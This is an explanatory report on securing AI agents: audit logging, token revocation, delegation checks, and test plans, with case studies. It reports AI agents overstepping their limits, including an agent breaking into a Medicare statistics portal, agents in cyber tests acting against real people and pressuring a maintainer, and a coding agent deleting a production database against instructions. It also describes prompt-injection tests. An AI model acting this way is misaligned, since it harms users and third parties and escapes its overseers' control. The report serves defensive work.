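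Rules about what outsiders can learn are harder, because they depend on more than one run. Suppose the agent emails a supplier whenever a customer complains about a lamp. On a day with no email, the supplier learns that nobody complained. Nothing in that day's log looks like a disclosure, and the leak is apparent only to someone who knows that the agent would have sent an email if a customer had complained. Garby and colleagues found a related flaw in CaMeL, which updates a variable's label only on the branch of the program that runs, so a secret can leak through the branch that it skips.

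A monitor can prevent such leaks by enforcing a stricter rule than the shop wants, but it will then also stop some harmless runs. This is partly why agents complete so many fewer tasks under CaMeL's policies.

Checking the plan before it starts avoids some of these limits, because the check can follow every path the program might take. Nikolaou and colleagues do this for CaMeL by converting the program into a finite set of states, which a model checker searches for any path that breaks a rule such as "every refund leads to a confirmation email". If it finds one, the planning model receives that path and tries again before the agent calls any tool.

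The method rejects some safe plans because it assumes a loop may stop after any number of rounds. It also needs a complete plan, but many agents choose each step only after getting the result of the last one.

### Intent, small steps and the content of a message

The steps in a run don't include Dana's intention. The broker can therefore receive the same kind of call, with the same details, whether she requested a refund or an impostor requested it in an email that the agent read while clearing her inbox. It then has to treat both calls the same way. Origin labels help because they let the broker check who supplied the order number.

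They don't help with the agent that emailed the other lamp buyers. Its instruction came from Dana and its data from the shop's own records, so every label is correct. Whether "sort out the complaint" covers emailing 30 other customers depends on what she meant.

A rule against harm that builds up over many harmless steps can be enforced once somebody sets a numerical limit. The 201st record clearly violates "at most 200 customer records a day", whereas "don't compile a list of our customers" gives no definite point at which to stop the agent. But the limit only approximates the rule the shop wants. An agent could stay within it and still read 6,000 records in a month, while a clerk with a legitimate batch of 300 would be blocked. Surapani and colleagues expect this kind of gradual harm to be discovered only in a later audit.

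The content of a message is a different problem. An agent might write to the right customer about the right order but tell her that the faulty lamp is safe to use. This violation does happen at a definite point, when the email is sent, so Schneider's result doesn't rule out enforcing a rule against it. But the monitor needs a program that can decide whether any given text breaks the rule, and nobody knows how to write one for "no dangerous advice", so a second model can only estimate the answer.

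Even a simple rule can fail to cover everything its author intended. Schneider notes that "no sending after reading" works only if the monitor recognises every way to send, including some deep in the system. The refund agent, for example, could send a customer's details in a refund's comment field as easily as in an email.

### Does identity solve agent security?

There is a good case for treating the rest as ordinary access control once the shop knows which agent is acting, for whom and within what limits. The ServiceNow flaw and LiteLLM's exposed master key were failures of identity and reach, and better control of both would have prevented much of the damage. Narrow permissions also limit the harm from an injection even if nobody recognises the attack. Even origin tracking depends on identity, because CaMeL can't check whether a recipient may read the order history without the recipient's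 identity.

The objection is that permissions limit what an agent can reach but not how it uses that access. Even if the shop narrowed the agent's access to one customer's history and a single email, the impostor could still get that history, because a legitimate request for a copy needs the same access. Surapani and colleagues found the same gap in the cloud providers' identity systems.

The objection is correct, but its importance depends on the task. For the $60 refund, a permission can specify the order, the amount and a single use, which leaves the agent little room for misuse. For an email, it can specify the recipient but not what the agent writes. For "sort out the complaint", it can specify almost nothing until somebody says what sorting it out involves. Dana's shop would gain more from sending order histories only to the address on the customer's account, and having a clerk confirm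 any new address, than from giving the agent a stronger credential.

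## Recording what agents did and withdrawing their access

When the refund agent emailed a customer's order history to an impostor, the email passed every check. The shop would learn of such a mistake only afterwards, perhaps when the real customer complained. It would then need a record of what the agent did and a way to stop the agent from doing more.

### A record of one refund

The broker should log the request and its decision before the refund goes out, then add the result when the order system answers. If it waited until the end, a crash could leave a paid refund with no record. For Dana's $60 refund, the finished record might look like this:

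| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 7 October 2026, 12:00:04 UTC | Puts records from different systems in order |
| Agent | refund-agent | Finds everything the agent has ever done |
| Running copy | Copy 7 | Lets the shop stop one copy out of twenty |
| Owner | Support software team | Shows who answered for the agent that day |
| Requester | Dana | Shows whose authority the agent used |
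| Chain of delegation | Dana → refund-agent | Gains a link if another agent takes part |
| Tool and arguments | Issue refund: order 4417, $60.00 | Shows exactly what the agent asked for |
| Source of the arguments | Dana's request | Would differ if an email had supplied the order number |
| Policy version | Refund policy, version 12 | Shows which rules applied |
| Decision | Allowed | Separates permission from outcome |
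| Result | Paid, reference 88213 | Links to the order system's own log |

The record includes the owner and policy version because looking them up later would give the shop only the current values. If the shop lowers the agent's limit to $50 next month, this refund will look like a violation to anyone who doesn't know that version 12 applied.

The broker should also record refusals. One refused attempt to refund order 4502 may be a mistake, but ten in an hour suggest that someone is trying to hijack the agent.

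The model's reasoning takes up far more space than these fields. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns that long reasoning chains produce large, repetitive logs in which useful information is hard to find. Six security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote this guide, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The shop could keep the short record of every refund for a year or more, but the full reasoning for only a few weeks.

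The rules for US federal agencies offer a benchmark for how long to keep logs. According to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026), a May 2026 memo requires agencies to keep logs searchable for six months and to synchronise the clocks used to timestamp them. It replaced broader rules from 2021, under which 20 of 23 agencies had missed a 2023 deadline. Agencies must also be able to retrieve logs for a year, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026). CISA warns that a log can be useless in an investigation if it arrives late, lacks details or has been reduced to summaries.

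### Making changes to the log visible

Someone who issues a false refund may also edit the log to hide it. To make edits visible, the broker can store a fingerprint with each record, computed from that record and the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

H computes the fingerprint. If someone changes a $180 refund in record 5 to $60, record 5 no longer matches h₅. Correcting h₅ breaks the match at record 6, and so on to the end of the log.

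An attacker who can rewrite the whole log can recompute every fingerprint, so the broker should send the latest fingerprint to a separate system, perhaps every minute. The attacker could then change only the last minute's records without detection. The fingerprints don't help if the broker never wrote a record or wrote a false one.

Fingerprints reveal a deletion but don't prevent it. In the guide's example, an agent that installs software updates can write anywhere on the company's machines. An insider without administrator rights asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The guide recommends giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete them until a person approves.

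### The order system's log and the agent's account

Suppose the agent reports that it refunded $60 on order 4417, but the order system's log shows $60 paid on order 4471. The shop should rely on the log, because it comes from the system that made the payment and the agent can't edit it. The agent's report is text from a language model and may be wrong even if nobody has tampered with it. CISA's guidance similarly treats AI outputs as derived data, not as authoritative records of events, according to Help Net Security.

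The order system's log also lacks Dana's original request and the policy, and it identifies both her and the agent only if the token contains both identities. The shop should therefore match the two logs by payment reference. If a refund appears only in the order system, either a clerk made it by hand or an agent bypassed the broker. If the broker logged a refund as paid but the order system has no record of it, the shop needs to investigate, because either log could be wrong.

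### When every field is correct

A complete, unaltered log can still mislead its readers. In one of the guide's scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. Because the agent's identity is genuine, the audit logs "appear legitimate and delay detection".

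At Dana's shop, an attacker might take over the parcel-tracking tool and have it report 50 parcels as lost. The log would correctly show that the refund agent paid 50 late-parcel refunds within its limits, but it would not identify the attacker who caused the payments. The source field would at least show that every "lost" status came from the same tool. This scenario is invented, but something similar happened to LiteLLM in October, when its own systems signed an attacker's malware.

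The loss also depends on how much the agent can access. The refund agent has no access to contracts, so an attempt to change one would be refused and trigger a warning, but the same change by the procurement agent would look like ordinary work. The guide advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this advice would exclude the refund agent, which the shop's register classes as high risk.

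Attribution gets harder when several agents contribute to a decision. If one agent plans a payment, another looks up the account and a third pays the wrong person, each log may cover only one step. Running the task again may not reveal the cause because, according to the guide, agents can act differently on identical prompts. Investigators therefore need a record of the inputs each agent received, linked by a shared task number.

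### How long a stolen token keeps working

Once the shop suspects an agent, it has to withdraw the agent's access. This can take longer than expected, because many systems check only a token's signature and expiry time, not whether the issuing server has revoked it.

Suppose the agent receives a 60-minute token for reading customer records and finishes its task in two minutes. The token remains usable for another 58 minutes. If a thief has copied it and the shop notices at minute 10, the token still works for 60 − 10 = 50 minutes at any system that doesn't recheck it. (Dana's refund token would be less useful to a thief, because it works only once.)

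The shop can shorten this period by issuing tokens that expire sooner, having each system check the token with the issuing server on every call, or having the server send a revocation signal to every system that accepts the token. The table assumes that the thief copies the token as soon as the server issues it.

| Method | Thief's access if the shop notices at minute 10 | If nobody notices | Cost |
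|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, never rechecked | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | One token request an hour for each copy of the agent |
| 5-minute token, never rechecked | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | Twelve requests an hour for each copy; work stops within 5 minutes if the server fails |
| 60-minute token, checked on every call | 10 minutes | 60 minutes | An extra request for every call; work stops at once if the server fails |
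| 60-minute token with revocation signals | 10 minutes plus delivery time, or 60 if the signal gets lost | 60 minutes | Every system has to receive signals and remember revoked tokens until they expire |

Only the shorter token helps when nobody notices the theft. But a thief who has taken over the running agent can request another token every five minutes, so the shop also has to disable the agent's identity to make the server refuse these requests.

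The guide warns about systems that reuse authorization decisions for a while to reduce the work of checking every call. In another of its scenarios, an agent that sorts support tickets relies on stored decisions after an attacker has compromised its scheduling component. The attacker reaches account-management functions that should have required a fresh check, then moves on to the agents for billing and refunds. The guide recommends checking identity and permission centrally for each request.

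For Dana's shop, five-minute tokens are probably enough for looking up orders. Refunds happen less often and are harder to undo, so an extra check on each one is worth the delay.

### Sub-agents and work already under way

Suppose the shop disables the refund agent after that agent has passed a job to the payments agent. The payments agent may still hold a valid token for the job, so the shop also has to find and revoke every token whose chain of delegation includes the refund agent. The payments agent's tokens from the accounts department have a different chain, so its work for that department can continue.

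This works only if the chain is complete. The guide notes that agents can start sub-agents that their operators don't always know about. It would prohibit unapproved delegation unless the delegation has an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. Participants in a NIST workshop in May said that isolating one machine may not stop an agent, because it can use many connected services, ExecutiveGov reported.

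Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advised the workshop that organisations should prepare for this before an incident by listing their agents' keys, service accounts and delegation tokens, and working out what they can isolate without interrupting their business.

Revoking access also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If the agent has given the order system a batch of 160 refunds to pay overnight, the order system may pay them under its own authority after the shop has disabled the agent. To prevent this, the order system has to check the agent's authority again when each payment is due. An abrupt stop can leave a task half finished. The shop can identify which refunds to check by hand by looking for records that have a decision but no result.

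Some of an agent's actions can't be undone, even if there is a good record of them and the agent's access is withdrawn. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't put them back.

### The October 2026 practices and the missing layer

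On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for agent incidents, the guidance that defines "uninstructed" actions. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices are for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, especially unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. Much of the advice would also suit a business that uses agents.

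The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The parts on records and withdrawal, as National Law Review summarises them, ask an organisation to:

- monitor the model, the software that runs it, the host machine and the network;
- keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs, including rejected tool calls, beyond the agent's reach;
- check key facts with people and with models from a different family;
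- shut down the affected run automatically, pause similar agents and revoke any credentials the agent accessed;
- confirm before restarting that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, objects that the four monitoring layers omit identity logs. These logs of logins, OAuth grants and API tokens show what a deployed agent did, and the agent doesn't write them itself.

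The practices do address identity to some extent. They call for least privilege and revocation, and ExecutiveGov notes that they refer to a NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens. But the criticism of the monitoring is fair, because if a thief uses the refund agent's token from another machine, nothing unusual happens in the agent's model, software or host. The login service and the order system might still show the same token in use from two places.

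The omission matters more to the shop than to an AI company. If an outside vendor hosts the refund agent, the vendor has most of the records from the four layers, while the shop has the logs of its own login service and order system. According to TechRadar, an AI company following the practices is also expected to revoke only the credentials it controls, so the shop would have to cancel the permissions it had granted. The shop should also look for anything the agent left behind, such as newly connected apps or notes for other agents.

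Participants in the May workshop discussed stronger controls on agents' service accounts and credentials. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST now plans to revise its main incident-response guidance and examine whether its guidance on logs needs to change.

### The Medicare portal

All of this assumes that somebody notices the problem fairly soon. In 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The agency didn't hear about it for about twelve weeks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to parliament.

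| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after reviewing past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check |
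| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability |

The agent had sent instructions through the server's public reporting interface and made the server carry them out. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The agent used no account or password, so faster token revocation would have made no difference.

The longest delay was the nearly eight weeks before OpenAI identified the incident. OpenAI could review the run in August, so it had evidence, but nobody had acted on it. The Australian government's systems also did not detect the break-in, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

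OpenAI then took another four weeks to notify the agency. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI told the government it had been "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, but OpenAI could have sent an early warning while it continued to check. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* adds that the inbox OpenAI emailed tended to attract hoaxes. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office after the email arrived.

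Delays like these can last longer than the logs are kept. TechRadar describes 90 days as a typical period for keeping logs. A system with that limit would have been within two days of deleting the June records when Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability. TechRadar also cites a case in which Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. The six months required of US federal agencies would have covered both cases, so that is a sensible minimum for the shop too.

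### What a record settles about responsibility

Suppose the agent refunds order 4471 instead of 4417 and the customer keeps the money. The log shows that Dana named the right order, copy 7 of the agent submitted the wrong one, and version 12 of the policy had no rule to compare the two order numbers. It also identifies the team that owned the agent, but it doesn't establish whether that team was careless in leaving out the rule or whether the software vendor has to cover the loss.

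The Medicare case shows the same gap on a larger scale. OpenAI acknowledged that its models had taken actions the company didn't intend, so there was little dispute about whose agent was involved. The Australian government still set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed an offence and whether existing law was adequate.

A company can settle some of this in advance. The guide recommends written policies that state who is legally accountable for an agent and who bears its risks. Contracts also matter because vendors may hold the records that an investigation needs. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in the May workshop wanted contracts to include audit rights, prompt notice of incidents and commitments to preserve evidence. Without such terms, the shop may have no right to the log that shows why copy 7 chose the wrong order.

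National Law Review expects the October practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, even though they are voluntary. It also expects their definitions to influence contracts and insurance questionnaires. The shop should be careful about copying those definitions, because the one for "SI control incident" excludes actions caused by prompt injection. If a vendor had to report only such incidents, it wouldn't have to tell the shop that a malicious email had hijacked the refund agent. The contract should instead require notice of any unauthorized use of the shop's systems or data, whatever caused it.

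## Testing the design against attacks and past incidents

Logs and contracts help the shop after something has gone wrong. Before the refund agent handles real money, an assessor can try to make it fail on a test copy of the order system.

### Seven tests and their pass marks

Surapani and colleagues offer a checklist for organisations about to deploy an agent. They ask for evidence to support each answer, such as a log excerpt or a test result. The plan below would produce that evidence for Dana's shop.

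| Test | What the assessor does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Unregistered agent | Starts a program that isn't in the register and has it request a refund | It gets no credential, and the log records the refusal |
| Copied token | Copies the refund agent's token, then tries it from another machine and on another system | Both attempts fail |
| Route round the broker | Calls the order system directly from the agent's machine, first with no credential and then with an old API key | Both calls fail |
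| Changed argument | Gets approval for $150 on order 4417, then submits $150 on order 4502, $151 on order 4417, and the approved refund twice | The order system pays $150 on order 4417 once and nothing else |
| Planted instruction | Hides unwanted instructions in 300 test emails and has the agent handle them | No refund, email or other change takes effect unless the clerk asked for it |
| Revocation | Disables the agent halfway through a batch of refunds | No new refund starts after that moment, and no lookup succeeds after five minutes |
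| Reconstruction | Gives one payment reference to someone who has never worked with the agent | Within an hour, and from the records alone, that person can name the requester, agent, owner, policy version, source of the order number, decision and result |

A broker that refused every request would pass most of these tests, so the assessor should mix in ordinary refunds and count the wrong refusals. Surapani and colleagues say studies almost always leave out this count. The shop might accept 2 wrong refusals in 200, but it should choose the limit before the test starts.

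The first four tests mostly check ordinary software, which gives the same answer each time, so a few attempts at each are enough. The planted instructions also test a language model, which may ignore an instruction once and follow it the next time. If each email had a 1% chance of causing harm, the agent would still have a 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5% chance of passing all 300. Passing them all therefore suggests a failure rate below about 1%, but only for emails like the ones in the test. A real attacker would adapt, so the assessor should also write new emails based on those that nearly worked. If the agent follows an instruction and the broker blocks the resulting action, the test still counts as a pass, provided the attempt appears in the log.

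To pass the copied-token test, the shop needs tokens tied to a key, as in DPoP, or a proxy that never gives the agent a token.

The revocation test should cover saved credentials and unfinished work. In one of Surapani and colleagues' scenarios, a user lets an agent query a database for an hour but revokes that access after 45 minutes. Queries made before minute 45 must succeed, and a query at minute 50 must fail even if the agent kept a copy of its credentials. The shop also needs to decide in advance what happens to a refund that the agent submitted but the order system hasn't yet paid.

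Many organisations would probably fail the reconstruction test. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. They treat such industry surveys as indicative only.

Two more tests cover limits that these seven miss. The assessor has the refund agent ask the payments agent for $450 on a $60 task, which the payments agent should refuse. Then the assessor submits fifty plausible $100 claims in one night, and the refunds should stop at the $1,000 budget.

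Some questions on the checklist are harder to turn into tests, such as whether any permission depends on the model telling the truth about its intentions, or whether two tools that are harmless separately could together disclose more than the task needs. Surapani and colleagues think neither question has a good answer yet for most deployments.

### Seven requirements and three configurations

The checklist comes from seven requirements, which Surapani and colleagues present as a proposal for others to criticise and extend. They rate three configurations against them:

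- **MCP with OAuth.** One organisation runs its own MCP servers, which check tokens from its own authorization server. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, a program can start with narrow permissions and ask for more when an operation needs them.
- **Amazon Bedrock Agents.** Amazon's cloud service runs each agent under a service role, an identity with a fixed set of permissions.
- **Two organisations.** An agent in one organisation passes part of a task to an agent in another. The two share no login service, policy language or log.

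| Requirement | What it means for Dana's refund | MCP with OAuth | Bedrock Agents | Two organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The shop can trace the refund through a verified chain to Dana | Partial | Substantial | None |
| Explicit delegation | A permission that software can check states what she delegated | Substantial | Partial | None |
| Narrowing | No agent passes on more authority than it received | None | None | None |
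| Limits on combined use | The task limits what the agent can learn from many lookups together | None | None | None |
| Expiry and revocation | The agent's authority ends when the task ends or Dana cancels it | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Enforcement at the call | An independent check can stop the refund before it happens | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Tamper-resistant records | Nobody can quietly alter the record, and it leads back to a person | Partial | Substantial | None |

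No configuration fully meets any of the requirements. Surapani and colleagues trace the common failures to components passing each other a credential without a description of the task. For example, when one Bedrock agent calls another, the second works under the role's permissions, even if the user delegated much less.

The ratings are based on specifications and official documentation, not on audits of working systems. The two-organisation configuration is illustrative because Surapani and colleagues found no documented system of that kind. Its column shows what existing protocols fail to provide, but two companies could agree on measures beyond those protocols.

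Bedrock's "substantial" rating for attribution looks generous. It got that rating because every call can be traced to a verified service role, but the role doesn't identify the person behind the request. The MCP configuration has the same gap and is rated only "partial". With Bedrock alone, Dana's shop would know which agent issued a $180 refund but not who asked for it.

Surapani and colleagues would combine MCP's narrow starting permissions with Bedrock's verified identities and managed logs, then add an independent check on the details of each call. For a single agent with fixed tools inside one organisation, they consider attribution and enforcement essential and records important. They would add the rest as the deployment grows.

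### One refusal and five places to make it

To show how the requirements work together, Surapani and colleagues trace a single attack on a calendar assistant.

1. A user asks the assistant to summarise the week's meetings. The system grants permission to read that week's calendar and nothing else.
2. The assistant reads the calendar, which the permission allows.
3. One invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The system labels the text as untrusted.
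4. The assistant tries to look up the salary. The system refuses, because the personnel database is outside the task and the idea came from untrusted text.
5. The assistant tries to email the outside address. The system refuses this too, since the user never delegated permission to send anything.
6. The system records the attempted email, the rule that stopped it and the source of the request.
7. The user sees the refusal and can confirm it, allow a narrower action or approve the email once.

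Neither refusal requires software to recognise the invitation as malicious. The last step is weaker than the others because it lets the user approve an attacker's request. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so the assistant should not offer "approve once" for an email like this one.

The same email can get a different result if the check sits somewhere else.

| Where the check sits | What happens to the email |
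|---|---|
| Beside the model | The check can block it, but doesn't know that the address came from the invitation unless another component supplies the label; a helper agent could also send the email by another route |
| Around the email tool | A rule against outside recipients blocks it, along with any outside email that the user did request |
| Gateway at the email service | The token is valid, so the gateway has to allow this email or refuse every outside email, unless the token also carries the chain of delegation |
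| In the software that coordinates the task, with source labels | The check refuses it for the right reason, but only if the request passes through that software |
| In the email service itself | The service can refuse it whatever route it took, but has little information about the task |

Surapani and colleagues conclude that no single place offers both knowledge of the task and control of every route. Dana's shop therefore needs checks in both the support software and the order system. But the trace is a worked example that nobody has run on real software.

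### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute ran 122 tests of how well AI agents can attack simulated computer networks. In 10 of them, in late July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to the institute's own August report, *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing*. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure a maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

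The exercise covered seven models, but two of them took all 19 actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are more informative than the overall 8%, but they aren't reliable rates either, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

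The exercise lacked a limit on what the agents could do outside the test. The institute had given them open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure what the models could do. It also had no dedicated system for monitoring the exercise live. Its general security monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

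A network filter that allowed downloads from chosen sites but blocked posts and messages would have helped. The institute already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. It is now adding them to these exercises, along with live monitoring that can block an action.

A stronger agent identity would have helped little, since the institute knew which agents it was running and the agents made new accounts for themselves. A stronger sandbox wouldn't have helped either, because none of the agents broke out. Bhushan contrasts this with other incidents in 2026 in which agents broke through the isolation around them.

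Better instructions might have reduced the problem. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its scope. But in some runs, agents with correct instructions also overstepped.

### The Salesloft Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected the chatbot to customers' other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. According to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client note from the law firm McDermott, intruders were in Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole those tokens.

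Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported for Google, in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that between 8 and 18 August the thieves used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce customers. They then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes Larsen as saying that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

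Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft of data. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift but didn't mention the token theft, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Salesloft also indicated at first that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to read email in a very small number of accounts.

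The copied-token test would have exposed the main weakness, because Salesforce accepted the tokens from the thieves' machines. Tying each token to a private key would have helped if Salesloft had kept the keys somewhere the intruders couldn't reach. Narrower permissions and a cap on exports would have reduced the loss. The thieves could query user accounts, support cases and sales records, and it's hard to see why a website chatbot would need to export all of them in bulk.

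Short lifetimes would have helped only if they covered refresh tokens, which were among those that Salesloft revoked. If the intruders took the tokens by the end of June, the stolen access still worked more than five weeks later. Other agents have long-lived tokens too. In the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), its working group on agent identity reports that members have seen agents' tokens with four-month lifetimes in production, and it wants most to expire within minutes.

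Registering Drift more carefully would not have stopped the theft, because Drift was a genuine application that customers had approved. Defences against prompt injection would not have helped, because no agent misbehaved. Nor would a customer's own broker, because the thieves used Salesloft's tokens to call Salesforce directly. Holding many customers' keys in one place, as Salesloft did, is also the main risk of a broker. The thieves deleted their query jobs, but Larsen and colleagues found the logs intact, so customers could still check what the thieves had accessed.

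### A coding agent and a production database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live production database that customers relied on. The founder describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane).

The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when a credential didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and found a token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the company's account at Railway, its hosting provider. Railway deleted the volume and the backups stored with it after a single request, without asking for confirmation. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no booking records for the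 customers at their counters.

Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's on the main facts but differs on whether Crane could have used a narrower token. Crane says every Railway token had full access. Abdelwahab says Railway offered tokens for a single project or environment, but acknowledges that its set-up process didn't make the choice clear. Both could be partly right, since limiting a token to one environment is different from limiting it to one kind of operation. A token for the test environment would have protected the live database, but a token for managing the live site's web addresses might still have been able to delete that site's data.

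Nothing stopped the agent from reading a powerful credential left on the machine, and the system that accepted the credential carried out an irreversible action immediately. A sandbox without stored keys would have prevented the first problem. Railway's dashboard already guarded against the second by keeping deleted volumes recoverable for 48 hours, and Railway has since added the same delay to the route the agent used. Requiring a person to approve the action on a separate screen would also have helped, as long as the agent could not complete the confirmation itself.

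The agent deleted the volume despite written instructions against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. When Crane later asked it why, it listed the rules it had broken, but an agent's account of its own actions is poor evidence of what caused them. A separate identity for the agent would not have prevented the deletion while the old token remained within its reach.

Surapani and colleagues advise that explicit delegation is less urgent in simple deployments, where one organisation runs one agent. PocketOS also shows a risk in this advice, because its deployment was nearly as simple and a permission limited to the task was one of the controls that could have prevented the deletion.

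Crane wrote before anyone knew whether the data could be recovered, and restored the service from a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the database, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's newer MCP connection, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and claims that with those tools "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". A fixed set of tools does limit the operations an agent can request, but the claim is too strong because the agent can still use a permitted operation on the wrong project.

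### How strong the evidence is

These incidents show what can go wrong without certain controls. They are weaker evidence that a particular control would have worked, because nobody has repeated the events with it in place. The PocketOS case comes closest to a comparison, since Railway treated the same deletion as reversible through one route and permanent through another. Public reports also favour failures, because an attack that a broker blocks rarely makes the news. The institute plans an independent review of its incident with the evaluation organisation METR, but they had not yet settled its scope when the report appeared.

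The designs themselves have very uneven support.

| Kind of evidence | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A description | Hartman's credential broker; NIST's tenets; the architecture proposed by Surapani and colleagues | Nobody has shown that all the parts work together |
| Tests by the designers | MiniScope; Randori; Zhu and Wang's quarantine for new credentials; Tallam's decision component | The designers chose the tests |
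| Tests by outsiders | CaMeL; Progent; Claude Code's auto mode | Developers of rival systems ran several of them, often on small or artificial tasks |
| Results from real use | Uber's token exchange; auto mode among Anthropic's staff | Each company reports on itself, and neither shows how many incidents its system prevented |

Only four of the agent-specific designs discussed so far clearly belong in the last two rows, and only auto mode belongs in both. CaMeL completed fewer tasks in outside tests than in its developers' own tests, and auto mode missed more overreaching actions in outside tests than in its developers' own, so the outside tests were useful. None of these tests covers a complete design, from registration to revocation.

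Older components such as OAuth, workload identity and sandboxing have a longer record. Surapani and colleagues found documented use of all three in production, which shows that organisations can run them but not that they stop a hijacked agent. The evidence on their use with agents comes from single organisations or single agents, so almost none shows how well they work between companies.

The review's own ratings are also judgements. Two of its authors separately rated ten families of mechanisms against the seven requirements and initially disagreed on 9 of the 70 ratings. Many of the 89 sources behind the ratings had not been peer reviewed.

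Better evidence would come from outside assessors who ran the same tests on several live deployments and published both the attacks that succeeded and the legitimate requests that each system refused. Current benchmarks such as AgentDojo measure attacks and completed tasks, but don't check each call against what the user delegated. Surapani and colleagues call for a shared test set that labels each call as authorized or unauthorized and lists the requirement that each unauthorized call breaks. They have sketched five scenarios but haven't built the test set.
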